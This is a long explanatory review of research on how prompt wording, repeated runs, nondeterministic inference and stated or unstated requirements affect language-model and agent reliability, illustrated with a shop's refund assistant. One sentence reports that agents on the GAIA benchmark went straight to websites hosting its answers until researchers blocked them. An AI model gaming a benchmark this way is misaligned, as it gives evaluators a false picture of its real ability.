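Six of the eight answers are correct, so the total variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The questions' averages, 1 and 0.5, each lie 0.25 from the overall mean of 0.75, so the variance between questions is 0.25² = 0.0625. The average variance within a question is (0 + 0.25)/2 = 0.125. Wording therefore accounts for 0.125/0.1875, or two thirds, of the total variance.

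By this measure, wording accounted for about half the variance in most of the open models and more than a quarter in Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. It accounted for more than half on MMLU and GPQA, while differences in difficulty dominated on the other four multiple-choice benchmarks.

The score depends on the questions and the edits as well as the model. If we add a third question that the model gets wrong in all four wordings, the total variance rises to 0.25, the average variance within a question falls to 0.083, and the share due to wording drops from two thirds to one third. The model now looks half as brittle, even though it handles questions A and B exactly as before. Harsher edits would raise the score for every model. The score is therefore useful mainly for comparing models on the same questions with the same edits.

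Romanou and colleagues ran each wording once, so a model that answers question B correctly half the time, whatever the wording, could also produce B's row of the table. They ran Claude at temperature zero, which should reduce this variation, but they couldn't measure what remained. They therefore treat the share as an upper bound on the effect of wording.

### Changes in model rankings

A single change altered the order of the six open models in 63% of cases. That sounds alarming, but the count includes any swap of two neighbours. Romanou and colleagues also report rank correlations, where 1 means an identical order. One swap of neighbours among six models gives:

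1 − 6 × (1² + 1²) / (6 × (6² − 1)) = 0.94

Typos gave an average correlation of 0.82, about what three such swaps would produce. Padding was much more disruptive, giving 0.67 with quotation marks and 0.63 with line breaks. The typical result should worry a team choosing between two models a point apart, but not one choosing between models thirty points apart.

In other recent work, the ranking of small models still changes with the prompt's wording. *MemToC* (2026) tests what a model does when a tool's result conflicts with the model's existing knowledge. Each model's rate of keeping its original answer varied by 7 to 15 points across three wordings. Qwen2.5-7B had the highest rate of any model under one wording and the lowest under another. Sclar and colleagues recommended publishing a range of scores over plausible formats, and *The Wording Effect* (2026) also argues for a range around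 the reported score. Such a range would at least show when two models are too close to rank.

### Reasoning and newer models

Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning to save computation, which may have made its losses larger. Most current models can write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a model that does so might notice a typo and correct for it. To test this, the team ran Claude Opus 4.5 with and without written reasoning on questions with typos, missing function words or extra spaces. Its accuracy fell from 92.0% to 89.2% without reasoning and from 93.0% to 90.6% with it, so reasoning reduced the loss by only 0.4 percentage points. The edits also lowered the quality of the reasoning, as scored by an LLM judge.

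*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), however, reports that simulated keyboard errors lowered GPT-5.4 Thinking's accuracy by 14.7 points, 1.6 times the loss with reasoning switched off, although the two versions were almost equally accurate on clean text. Inserting filler words did little harm to the models in the main experiments, so the damage seems to come from misspelt words rather than a longer prompt. These results don't establish how GPT-5 would have done with more reasoning, but they give little reason to assume that its losses would have disappeared.

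Two studies from autumn 2026 include newer models, and their results suggest different conclusions. *AlienBench* (2026) asks models to invent a creature and scores how structurally novel it is. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 4.26 with the original prompt, 6.57 with a version that begins "Picture an organism" and 3.80 with one that begins "Describe, in detail, a creature". GPT-6 Astra's average ranged from 2.13 to 5.07. Claude ranked first of four models with the original prompt and third with two of the five rewordings. But each average covers only ten responses to a creative task, so random variation could account for much of these differences. One rewording also says that the creature "evolved", which may lead to a different kind of answer.

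The other study, *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), is about decisions in which protecting someone conflicts with the wider consequences. Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote 285 prompts, and the researchers excluded any rewrite that either of two other models rejected. On the remaining 262, none of the four models tested showed a statistically reliable shift in how often it put protection first. Individual decisions could still have changed without moving the overall rate. Neither study has correct answers to score against, so they can't show whether typos still make the newest models less accurate.

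### The objection that scoring creates the sensitivity

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the sensitivity in earlier studies arose because the scoring software failed to recognise correct answers. One common method takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, instead of reading a written answer. Another searches the reply for a pattern, such as a letter in brackets. Either method can mark a correct answer wrong when a new prompt format leads the model to express it differently.

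They tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates, and scored the answers both by such rigid methods and with an LLM judge. The judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, received the question, the correct answer and the model's reply. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under rigid scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points, compared with half a point under the judge. For four open models, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 with rigid scoring to 0.92 with the judge.

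The problem is rigid scoring, which software can avoid. For the MATH benchmark, Hua and colleagues used a program that recognises equivalent mathematical expressions, and the model rankings it produced were as stable as the judge's.

The objection applies directly to the older studies. Sclar and colleagues relied mainly on option probabilities, and Mizrahi and colleagues required an exact string match on the BIG-bench tasks. The objection probably also applies to part of Brittlebench, where software extracts a letter from a tag that the model has to write. In the reasoning experiment, Romanou and colleagues excluded questions for which they couldn't extract an answer, and Claude's score without reasoning fell by an average of 2.8 points. In the main results, the same three changes lowered its score by an average of 5.1 points. The two analyses weight the benchmarks differently, so the figures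 aren't strictly comparable, but missing answers may explain some of the difference. They can't explain the whole loss, since Claude's score also fell when only the answers that the software could read were counted.

Whether an answer is wrong or merely unreadable can matter less for a product than for a benchmark. If a rewording leads the refund assistant to write "I've refunded the pan" instead of calling the refund tool in the agreed format, the harness can't act on the message and the customer gets no money. A lenient judge might still credit the model with the right decision. Rigid scoring is a misleading measure of what a model knows, but it is quite realistic when another program has to read the output.

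LLM judges have a similar weakness because they also depend on prompts. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) studies this with 50 judge prompts that differ in details such as "Act as a judge" or "You are an expert evaluator". To check their LLM judge, Hua and colleagues had people mark a sample of answers, and the people largely agreed with the judge.

The human marks also show how often the template changed the result on an individual question. For each benchmark, the annotators looked at one model's answers to 50 questions under all twelve templates. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2's answers were all correct or all incorrect for 86% of the questions. For the other 14%, at least one template changed the result, although the model's overall accuracy barely moved. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, results were the same under every template for only 52% of the questions, and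 many of the answers may have been guesses. Over all six benchmarks, the figure was 73%. Hua and colleagues read these numbers as evidence of stability, which is fair for average accuracy, but a customer whose request falls in the remaining 27% still gets a right or wrong answer depending on the wording.

### No wording is best everywhere

Average accuracy can stay stable while individual answers change, because the gains and losses cancel. Suppose the shop tries two versions of its prompt on ten customer messages. Both versions handle five messages correctly, only the first handles another three, and only the second handles the remaining two. The totals are eight and seven, so the versions look nearly equivalent, but their results differ on half of the messages.

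Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam, measures this effect. The global span is the difference between the best and worst wordings' average scores, here 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1. The local span is the difference between the best and worst result for each message, averaged over messages, here 0.5. The interaction fraction is the share of the local span that no fixed ranking of wordings can explain:

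1 − global span / local span = 1 − 0.1/0.5 = 80%

The fraction would be zero if one wording were best for every message and another worst for every message. It averaged 54% across eleven test sets and four models with up to 8 billion parameters. It exceeded 70% on some test sets but was 15% on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion task where a few wordings did badly on nearly every example.

The fraction is a share of best-to-worst gaps, not of variance, so it can't be compared directly with the brittleness scores from Romanou and colleagues. It also counts arbitrary flips as interaction, so a high value shows that the effect of a wording differs between examples, but not that anyone could predict which wording suits which example. For the shop, this mainly means that picking the wording with the best average won't remove the problem. A developer who rewrites line 4 should compare the old and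 new results case by case, since the total can stay the same even when several customers who used to get refunds no longer do.

### Training models to ignore wording

Developers who can retrain a model may be able to make it less sensitive to a prompt's wording. The simplest method is to train on several wordings of every instruction. Sadrieh found that this generally raised accuracy, but did less to make individual answers consistent. One possible reason is that different wordings pull the model's parameters in different directions. In a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, 57% of the parameters received opposing updates from at least two wordings, and averaging the updates cancelled about a fifth of their size.

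Sadrieh's method, Prompt-TIES, deals with these conflicts by first discarding the smallest fifth of the values in each wording's update. For each parameter, it then finds the direction with the greater total weight and averages only the updates that point in that direction.

Compared with plain averaging, this method reduced the variance of an example's score across wordings from 0.119 to 0.067 on the 1-billion-parameter Llama and from 0.111 to 0.056 on a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model. These figures cover only examples that a model could solve in at least one wording, so consistently wrong answers don't lower the variance. For the two 8-billion-parameter models, Sadrieh trained only a small set of added weights. There the method helped Llama somewhat, though less than a rival method did, and it didn't help Qwen.

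The result also depends on the scoring method. The main score measures how much of the reference answer's text appears in the model's answer. When Sadrieh instead checked whether the correct option had the highest probability, the variance fell only from 0.170 to 0.151 on the small Llama and from 0.064 to 0.063 on the small Qwen. The apparent benefit of size also shrank. After ordinary training on several wordings, the larger Llama had about a quarter of the smaller one's variance by text overlap (0.031 against 0.114), but nearly as much by option probability (0.154 against 0.165). Sadrieh argues that text overlap is closer to real use because a deployed model writes its answer instead of choosing from a list.

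Even by that measure, the models were still very sensitive to wording after training. Averaged over the training methods, the gap between the best and worst wordings was 34% of the average score for the larger Llama model and 57% for the smaller one.

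## Experiments that repeat the same prompt

An assistant can also give different answers to the same prompt. At ordinary temperatures, random sampling explains this. Greedy decoding at temperature zero should prevent it, but nearly all hosted models can still produce different text.

### Why temperature zero isn't repeatable

Computers keep only a limited number of digits and round after every operation. With three digits, 1,230 + 23.4 comes to 1,250 instead of 1,253.4, so a total can depend on the order of the additions. In Python, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost to rounding in the first addition, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. These examples come from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by the AI company Thinking Machines, which also reports that adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders gave 102 different totals.

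A language model computes a huge number of such sums for every token. The operations it uses to produce text add their numbers in a fixed order, and multiplying the same two matrices a thousand times on a graphics processor gives exactly the same result each time. Thinking Machines found that the variation has a different cause from the one many engineers blamed, which was that graphics processors run thousands of calculations at once and may finish them in a different order each time.

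The order of the additions changes with the batch size, which is the number of requests the server processes together. A quiet server may split one long sum across several processor cores to keep them all in use, while a busy server gives each core whole sums. A customer's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service, but not on what they write.

Most rounding differences have no effect on the text, because one token usually scores well above the others. They matter when the top two scores are nearly equal. If "refund" scores 14.2071 and "cannot" scores 14.2069, an error in the fourth decimal place can decide which one the software picks, and every later token depends on that choice.

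To measure the effect, the engineers sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, which ended partway through a sentence about Feynman's birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are correct, so the experiment measures how often the text varies, but not how often a decision would change.

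The fix is to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. For example, software that splits 1,000 numbers among four cores normally gives each core 250, so the size of each piece depends on how many cores are in use. The modified software always uses pieces of 256, with the remaining 232 in the last one. With this change, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but the software was slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first modified version and 42 with an improved one.

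The result may still change on different hardware or with a different software version. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and type of graphics processors affect the output. The problem is worse for reasoning models, since a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of reasoning and sometimes a different final answer. A company that rents a model on someone else's servers can't change the hardware or software.

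### A repeatable system can still be brittle

A system is repeatable if it gives the same output each time it receives the same input, and brittle if its behavior changes when the input is reworded without changing the meaning. A program that approved refunds whenever the customer's message contained an even number of letters would be repeatable but brittle, because adding "hello" to the message would reverse every decision. An assistant that had an 80% chance of approving any eligible refund, however the request was worded, would not be repeatable, but it wouldn't be brittle either, because rewording the request would not change the chance of approval.

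A deterministic model still has near-ties between tokens, but it resolves each one the same way every time it gets the exact same prompt. An extra comma changes all the scores slightly, so the model may choose a different token. If a tester runs a deterministic assistant once per case, it could pass without any sign that the decision was close. Several runs at a normal temperature might have revealed this.

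Determinism still helps developers find faults, because they can reproduce a bad answer exactly. It would also remove the variation between runs that Brittlebench couldn't separate from the effect of wording.

### Five runs of the same task

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested both properties in agents, which are language models that use tools over several steps. It covered 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku in 2024 to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026.

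One of their two benchmarks, τ-bench, tests an agent similar to the refund assistant. The agent handles customer service for an airline, talks to a simulated customer and can look up, change or refund bookings. It passes a task if the database ends in the correct state. An earlier audit had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team used the other 26. The second benchmark, GAIA, has 165 questions that require searching the web, using files and reasoning in several steps.

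The protocol was to run every task five times, at temperature zero where possible. Reasoning models don't offer that setting, so some of their variation comes from random sampling. The simulated customer's messages and the web pages that GAIA agents visit can also differ between runs, so the agent may not cause every difference.

The outcome consistency score compares the variance of a task's results with the largest variance that pass-or-fail results can have. If a task succeeds in a share p of its runs, the variance is p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p is one half. Then:

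1 − p(1 − p)/0.25 = 1 − 4p + 4p² = (2p − 1)²

Suppose the refund assistant handles three test cases five times each:

| Case | Successes | p | (2p − 1)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unopened frying pan | 5 of 5 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Gift card | 4 of 5 | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| Leaking kettle | 3 of 5 | 0.6 | 0.04 |

The agent succeeds in 80% of runs, but its consistency is only 1.40/3, or 0.47. This score reflects only the runs that took place, and it tends to overstate the system's consistency. An agent with a true success rate of 50% on every task would score 0.2 on average over five runs, instead of zero, because chance makes the results split unevenly.

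An early preprint of the study used a faulty version of this formula. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, that version gave a score of zero to every task whose runs didn't all agree, so the gift card case would have counted as completely inconsistent. The preprint's consistency figures are therefore out of date.

In the corrected results, outcome consistency averaged over the two benchmarks ranges from 0.55 to 0.87, while accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action from one run to the next, but in different orders. Small models were often as consistent as large ones. Consistency also varied with the type of task. On Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5, overall consistency, which also covers the agent's steps and use of resources, is 0.84 on τ-bench but 0.61 on GAIA.

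Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved only slightly during two years of rapid gains in accuracy. But their consistency score is the same for an agent that always fails and one that always succeeds. They chose this deliberately, because they wanted a measure that doesn't depend on accuracy and because predictable failures are easier to manage. If the shop knows that its assistant always mishandles faulty goods, it can send those customers to staff. However, a customer who needs a refund wouldn't call an assistant reliable if it always failed to help.

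### Succeeding every time

τ-bench introduced the measure pass^k, the chance that all k runs of a task succeed. If each run has a 90% chance of success and the runs are independent, pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or 43%.

That figure assumes that every task is equally hard. The three systems below all succeed in 90% of runs:

| Success rates across tasks | Average | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on every task | 90% | 43% |
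| 100% on half, 80% on the other half | 90% | 58% |
| 100% on nine tenths, 0% on one tenth | 90% | 90% |

In the second row, pass^8 is (1 + 0.8⁸)/2. Concentrated failures raise the figure, as in the earlier example with a 75% average. For a system with average success rate a, pass^k lies between a^k and a. Raising an average to the power k can therefore badly underestimate how many tasks always succeed.

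*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) reports that agents with a 60% success rate in a single run on τ-bench could fall to 25% over several trials. If all tasks were equally hard, the share that succeeded in every run would drop from 60% to 22% by the third run and below 2% by the eighth. Gupta's own experiments used older models and only two runs per configuration. In simulated travel bookings, 87.5% of single runs succeeded and 75% of tasks succeeded both times, which implies that no task failed twice. The failures therefore seemed to be due to chance rather than to particular hard tasks, but two runs of a few tasks can't establish that.

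Pass^3 can be calculated for some of the models on τ-bench from the scores on Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* page and the matching pages for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. These scores fit three runs of each of the 26 tasks, not five. For example, GPT-5.5's accuracy of 79.5% matches 62 successes in 78 runs, but no whole number of successes in 130 runs gives that percentage. With three runs, a task with mixed results scores 1/9 for consistency, so the number of mixed tasks can be calculated from the overall consistency score.

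| Model | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Tasks with mixed results | Tasks passed all three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.76 | 7 | 1 to 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.80 | 6 | 12 or 13 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.83 | 5 | 18 or 19 |

A leading model from 2026 gave mixed results on only two fewer tasks than a small model from 2024, so the difference in their consistency scores could easily be chance. But pass^3 rose from at most 12% to around 70%. At least on this benchmark, the conclusion that reliability has barely improved depends heavily on counting consistent failure as reliable. GPT-5.5 still gave mixed results on about a fifth of the tasks, which is a lot for a system that issues refunds.

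### Injected faults and paraphrases

To test how agents cope with technical problems, Rabanser and colleagues made some tool calls fail with timeouts, server errors and other common faults. They divided accuracy with faults by accuracy without them and capped the result at 1. Averaged over both benchmarks, scores ranged from 0.81 to 1.00, and most were close to 1.

They also had GPT-4o write five casual paraphrases of each task, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. A question about the population of France's capital, for example, became "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower?" The scores, calculated in the same way, ranged from 0.76 to 0.96. GPT-5.2 scored 0.87 on τ-bench, which means its success rate fell from 60% to about 53%. GPT-5.5 scored 1.00, so it had no net loss.

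Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents handle technical faults well but remain sensitive to wording. The two tests weren't equally severe, though. The paraphrases affected every task, while each tool call had a 20% chance of triggering a fault. According to the published pseudocode, the software then tried up to three times to recover before the agent saw any error, with chances of success of 30%, 50% and 70%. The share of calls that ended in a fault was therefore:

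0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021

An agent that made ten tool calls would encounter a fault in about 20% of runs. Without the software's retries, it would have encountered one in almost 90%. The high scores show that agents cope with occasional faults, but we can't use them to compare faults with paraphrases.

The paraphrase score is an average, so gains and losses can cancel out, and its cap at 1 hides any net gain. Claude 3 Haiku also scored 1.00 on τ-bench, although it had little accuracy to lose. Several models lost more on GAIA than on τ-bench, possibly because a τ-bench airline agent has only a few valid actions to choose from, while an agent that misreads a GAIA question can start a completely different web search.

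The study used one harness per benchmark, and Rabanser and colleagues warn that another harness could give quite different results. They also note that running models at temperature zero may overstate the reliability of products that use a higher setting. On GAIA, the Princeton researchers found that agents went straight to websites hosting the benchmark's answers, so they blocked common sites of this kind for the final version.

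### Does enough capability make reliability redundant?

Two agents with the same accuracy can fail very differently. One may fail on the same tasks every time, which lets developers identify and fix them, while the other fails on different tasks each time. A model that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, so Rabanser and colleagues accept that developers wouldn't need to measure reliability separately if they could make models 100% accurate. But they argue that current models are far from that on realistic tasks and that new benchmarks keep getting harder.

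The bounds on pass^k show how much room this leaves:

| Average success rate | Lowest possible pass^8 | Highest possible pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 79.5% (GPT-5.5 on τ-bench) | 16% | 79.5% |
| 90% | 43% | 90% |
| 99% | 92% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 99.2% | 99.9% |

Accuracy is a poor guide to how often eight runs will all succeed when it is 79.5%, but it nearly determines that rate when it is 99%. If eight successes are enough, the objection therefore starts to hold well below 100% accuracy. But with 99% accuracy, the chance that 1,000 runs all succeed can still be anywhere from almost zero to 99%. High accuracy on a benchmark's own wording also doesn't guarantee the same accuracy when customers phrase things differently. GPT-5.5's paraphrase score on τ-bench suggests that accuracy on the original wording and on paraphrases may improve together, but that score comes from one model on 26 tasks.

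### How many runs a regression test needs

Suppose the refund assistant handles 90% of test conversations correctly, and a new line in the prompt lowers this to 87%. A fall of this size, similar to one recorded in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, means 30 more mishandled conversations per thousand. The shop tests each version on n independent conversations and compares the two scores. The variance of the difference between them is:

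(0.9 × 0.1 + 0.87 × 0.13)/n = 0.2031/n

By the usual 5% standard, a difference is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For an 80% chance of crossing that threshold, which statisticians call 80% power, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total:

0.03 = 2.8 × √(0.2031/n)

n = 2.8² × 0.2031/0.03² ≈ 1,770

The shop therefore needs about 1,800 trials of each version. Larger falls are much easier to detect:

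| Success rate after the edit | Trials needed per version |
|---|---|
| 87% | 1,770 |
| 85% | 680 |
| 80% | 200 |
| 70% | 60 |

The evaluation sets of 50 to 200 cases that Commey recommends can therefore catch serious damage, but with 200 trials per version the shop has only about a 15% chance of detecting the three-point fall. If the shop instead blocked every edit that lowered the score, it would block nearly half of the harmless edits by chance.

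Running both versions on the same cases can help. Cases that both versions pass or both fail say nothing about which is better, so only the disagreements matter. If the versions disagree on a share d of cases, the variance of the difference for each pair is d − 0.03², and:

n = 2.8² × (d − 0.03²)/0.03²

Suppose 4% of the cases pass only with the old version and 1% pass only with the new one. Then d is 0.05, and the shop needs about 430 paired cases. If every case is equally hard and fails at random, the versions disagree on 0.9 × 0.13 + 0.1 × 0.87, or 20.4% of cases. The formula gives 1,770 again, so pairing doesn't help.

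Pairing therefore saves more test cases when the system is more consistent. GPT-5.5 had mixed results on five of the 26 τ-bench tasks. Each task was run three times, so when the results were mixed, two of the three possible pairs of runs disagreed. Two runs of the same system would thus disagree on about 5/26 × 2/3, or 13%, of the tasks. If an old and a new prompt disagreed at that rate, detecting a three-point fall would take about 1,100 paired cases.

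The shop could also run each of its 200 cases many times, which is a good way to find out whether an edit broke one of them. But as with clean test runs, repetition doesn't replace a larger set of cases.

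## Experiments that vary which requirements a prompt states

Rewording a prompt or running it again doesn't change its requirements. Researchers have also added and removed requirements to see how a model handles the missing ones. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) use a travel assistant as their example. Its prompt specifies a friendly, casual tone, prohibits bookings and requires the assistant to clarify ambiguous preferences. A customer then asks for a seven-day trip to China in July.

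The prompt is underspecified because it doesn't state whether the itinerary should mention visas or warn about the weather. An itinerary satisfies the prompt with or without a visa reminder, but a traveller who relies on an itinerary without the reminder may not get into the country.

### How the experiment worked

The Carnegie Mellon team chose three tasks: giving travel advice, writing product descriptions and explaining code. For each task they compiled 20 plausible requirements. Some came from published prompts, and GPT-4o suggested others by brainstorming likely failures and by reviewing the mistakes of smaller models. Three people reviewed the suggestions, and the team kept any that at least one of them considered important. Of the 60 requirements, 40% were conditional, like the visa reminder, which matters only for trips abroad.

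The team arranged each task's requirements in a circle and wrote 20 prompts, each stating ten neighbouring requirements. Every requirement therefore appeared in half of the prompts. Each model answered 100 test inputs with each prompt.

Automatic validators checked every answer against all 20 requirements, including the unstated ones. Some validators were short programs, and others were LLM judges following a written plan. A person reviewed 1,095 of the judges' verdicts and agreed with 95.6% of them on average.

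### Requirements that models met without instructions

Leaving a requirement out of the prompt lowered compliance with it by 22.6 percentage points on average across Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini. In 41.1% of cases, however, the model still met the unstated requirement in at least 98% of its answers.

| Kind of requirement | Met almost always when unstated |
|---|---|
| All | 41.1% |
| Format | 70.7% |
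| Content | 39.9% |
| Style | 32.0% |
| Applies to every request | 53.2% |
| Conditional | 22.9% |
| Taken from published prompts | 65.2% |
| Found by reviewing models' mistakes | 21.5% |

The figure for conditional requirements is probably too high, because the validators counted an answer as passing whenever the requirement didn't apply to it. If a fifth of customers travel abroad and the assistant doesn't mention visas in half of those conversations, it still scores 90%.

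The overall figure depends on how the team built the list. About 42% of the requirements came from reviewing models' mistakes, so models were likely to miss them. In a replication on health advice and lesson planning, the share of unstated requirements that models met almost always was only 25.1%. The validators are also not accurate enough for the 98% threshold. If a validator wrongly failed 3% of good answers, a model that met a requirement every time could still score below the threshold. The shop can't use these percentages to predict how many of its own unwritten rules a model will follow. The contrast between common formatting habits and special cases is more useful, and the replication found a similar advantage for formatting.

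Models met 65.2% of the requirements from published prompts even when the prompt didn't state them, and only 14.3% of those requirements were conditional. The sample of prompts was small, but it suggests that developers state many requirements they could leave out, because models meet them by default, and overlook special cases.

### Changes to the prompt or the model

Compliance with an unstated requirement also depended on the rest of the prompt. Its standard deviation across prompts was 8.9 points, more than twice the figure for stated requirements. After Yang and colleagues excluded requirements that conflicted with others, the standard deviations were over 7 points for unstated requirements and 0.8 for stated ones. This gap is partly because compliance with stated requirements was near 100%, which left little room for variation. But editing a line about tone may still change how often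 the assistant mentions visas.

Model updates had a similar effect. The team ran the same prompts on three versions of GPT-4o from 2024 and on Llama 3, 3.1 and 3.3. Compliance fell in 22.9% of the combinations of prompt, requirement and update. Many of these falls may be noise, since each score is based on only 100 answers. Falls of more than 20 points are unlikely to be due to chance, because the standard error of the difference is at most about 7 points. Falls of that size affected 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones.

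At that rate, if a product relies on 20 unstated requirements, each update would make the model much less likely to meet about one of them. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to write product descriptions that were easy to skim. A developer who had never asked for skimmable text would probably have had no test for it either. These are old models, and newer ones may be steadier, but training can still change a model's default behaviour without making it worse at following instructions.

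### Why stating everything is not enough

Models complied with requirements less often when a prompt stated many of them, so writing every requirement down is only a partial fix. When a prompt stated only one requirement, models complied 98.7% of the time. With 19 requirements, average compliance fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3. If GPT-4o had met each requirement 85% of the time, independently of the others, it would have met all 19 in about 5% of answers (0.85¹⁹).

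Some requirements conflict. In 11.4% of pairs, stating one requirement lowered compliance with the other by more than five points. For example, asking for a code explanation that beginners can understand made models less likely to describe error handling. Other drops in compliance had no obvious cause. GPT-4o's compliance with a request for analogies and examples fell by 81.3 points as the prompt listed more requirements. Yang and colleagues attribute this drop to a limited capacity for following many instructions at once.

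Even so, the average loss from crowding was smaller than the 22.6 points lost by omitting requirements. Developers should usually state any important requirement that the model doesn't meet by default. The argument for omitting requirements applies mainly to those the model already meets.

### How many instructions current models can follow

Later models can follow more instructions, but small error rates still add up. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked five models to write essays that followed 10 to 160 rules, most of which named a word to include or avoid. A program checked every rule. The table gives the share of essays that followed all of them.

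| Rules | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94% | 92% | 85% |
| 20 | 75% | 83% | 59% |
| 40 | 24% | 31% | 12% |
| 80 | 0% | 2% | 0% |

A model that followed each rule independently 96.5% of the time would follow all 40 only about 24% of the time (0.965⁴⁰ ≈ 0.24). Sonnet did about as badly with 40 rules, so its result doesn't necessarily show a collapse.

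Models reach their limit much sooner when the rules are harder. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models on constraints such as avoiding a letter of the alphabet or writing an exact number of paragraphs. The best model, GPT-5.5, satisfied all the constraints in a prompt less than half the time once there were seven. Twelve of the models fell below half with three or fewer. Failures on different constraints were nearly independent, so no combination of constraints avoided the problem. Letting a model correct its own answer or try five times raised the limit by only one or two constraints.

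*AGENTIF* (2025) tests models on instructions from real agent applications, which average 1,723 words and about 12 constraints. *Instruction Capacity*, a review by Kutomanov (2026), reports that the best model tested followed fewer than 30% of these instructions completely. Distyl AI's *IFScale* sets a more artificial task, asking for a business report that contains up to 500 listed keywords. According to the same review, the best of the 20 models tested included 68% of the keywords when the list had 500.

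Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026), in *LIFT*, report better results when each constraint applies to one section of a document. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 out of 1 on such tasks, some of which had dozens of constraints. No model scored above 0.85 when the constraints applied to the whole answer, even though those tasks had far fewer constraints. The two sets of tasks weren't matched, so scope may not explain the whole gap. The score is a weighted share of the constraints met, so it can be high even if few documents meet them all. Still, the shop could reasonably expect less trouble from a rule about gift cards than from another rule about every reply.

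The measured loss from adding instructions also depends on how researchers score answers. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports that the number of instructions alone predicts performance to within about 10%. Kutomanov reports that, in the same work, an LLM judge passed 65.7% of answers to prompts with ten instructions, while programs passed 21.3%. Scores from LLM judges, including many of those from Carnegie Mellon, may therefore understate the losses from long lists.

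### Choosing which requirements to state

Yang and colleagues also tested software that searches for a better prompt. They started with prompts that stated 19 requirements and ran them on Llama 3.3. An existing optimiser called COPRO proposes new versions of a prompt and keeps those that an LLM judge rates highly. The team's variant, COPRO-R, replaces the judge's general rating with the validators' scores for individual requirements. Their Bayesian optimiser only changes which requirements the prompt includes, using earlier results to choose the next combination. These three optimisers could try nine prompts each, while OpenAI's prompt optimiser rewrote the prompt once without testing the new version.

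| Prompt | Code explanation | Travel advice | Product descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.4% | 80.3% | 83.5% |
| OpenAI's optimiser | 77.4% | 79.8% | 84.5% |
| COPRO | 80.4% | 78.5% | 86.8% |
| COPRO-R | 84.2% | 81.1% | 91.3% |
| Bayesian | 77.3% | 81.0% | 92.2% |

Compliance rose by 5.8 points with COPRO-R and 3.8 with the Bayesian optimiser, but neither method gained a full point on travel advice. The Bayesian prompts were 41% to 45% shorter, which supports the idea that many stated requirements were redundant. Part of COPRO-R's advantage over ordinary COPRO came from its larger budget. When the team matched the two methods' spending on code explanation, ordinary COPRO scored only 0.2 points lower. The validators both guided the search and scored the results, so a prompt that benefited from their mistakes would have looked like an improvement.

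### When detail hurts and when omission helps

Commey's experiment, in which generic rules made an assistant that answers from documents perform worse, also included a data-extraction task. The table shows how many of 30 cases passed with each prompt.

| Model and task | Task prompt alone | Generic rules added | Full system prompt | Guidance written to avoid conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, extraction | 4 | 22 | 30 | 25 |
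| Qwen 2.5, documents | 26 | 9 | 16 | 21 |
| Llama 3, extraction | 0 | 2 | 28 | 29 |
| Llama 3, documents | 19 | 22 | 16 | 16 |

The generic rules that lowered Qwen's document score by 17 passes raised its extraction score by 18. The extraction checker accepted only bare JSON, a format that other programs can read, and the original prompt often produced JSON wrapped in explanations or formatting marks. The extra instructions about output supplied a requirement that the original prompt had failed to convey. The document task already worked fairly well, so there was less for additions to fix and more they could disrupt. Even guidance to preserve the task's own rules lowered both models' document scores, although these falls were smaller and, with 30 cases, could be due to chance. Both models are small, and a larger one might handle the additions better.

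Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, removed one constraint from each of many programming problems. Averaged over ten models, accuracy fell by 11.8 points on HumanEval, where a short description is almost the whole specification. It fell by only 0.9 points on LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition problems with detailed descriptions, input limits and worked examples. When one part of a LiveCodeBench problem is missing, the other parts often imply it.

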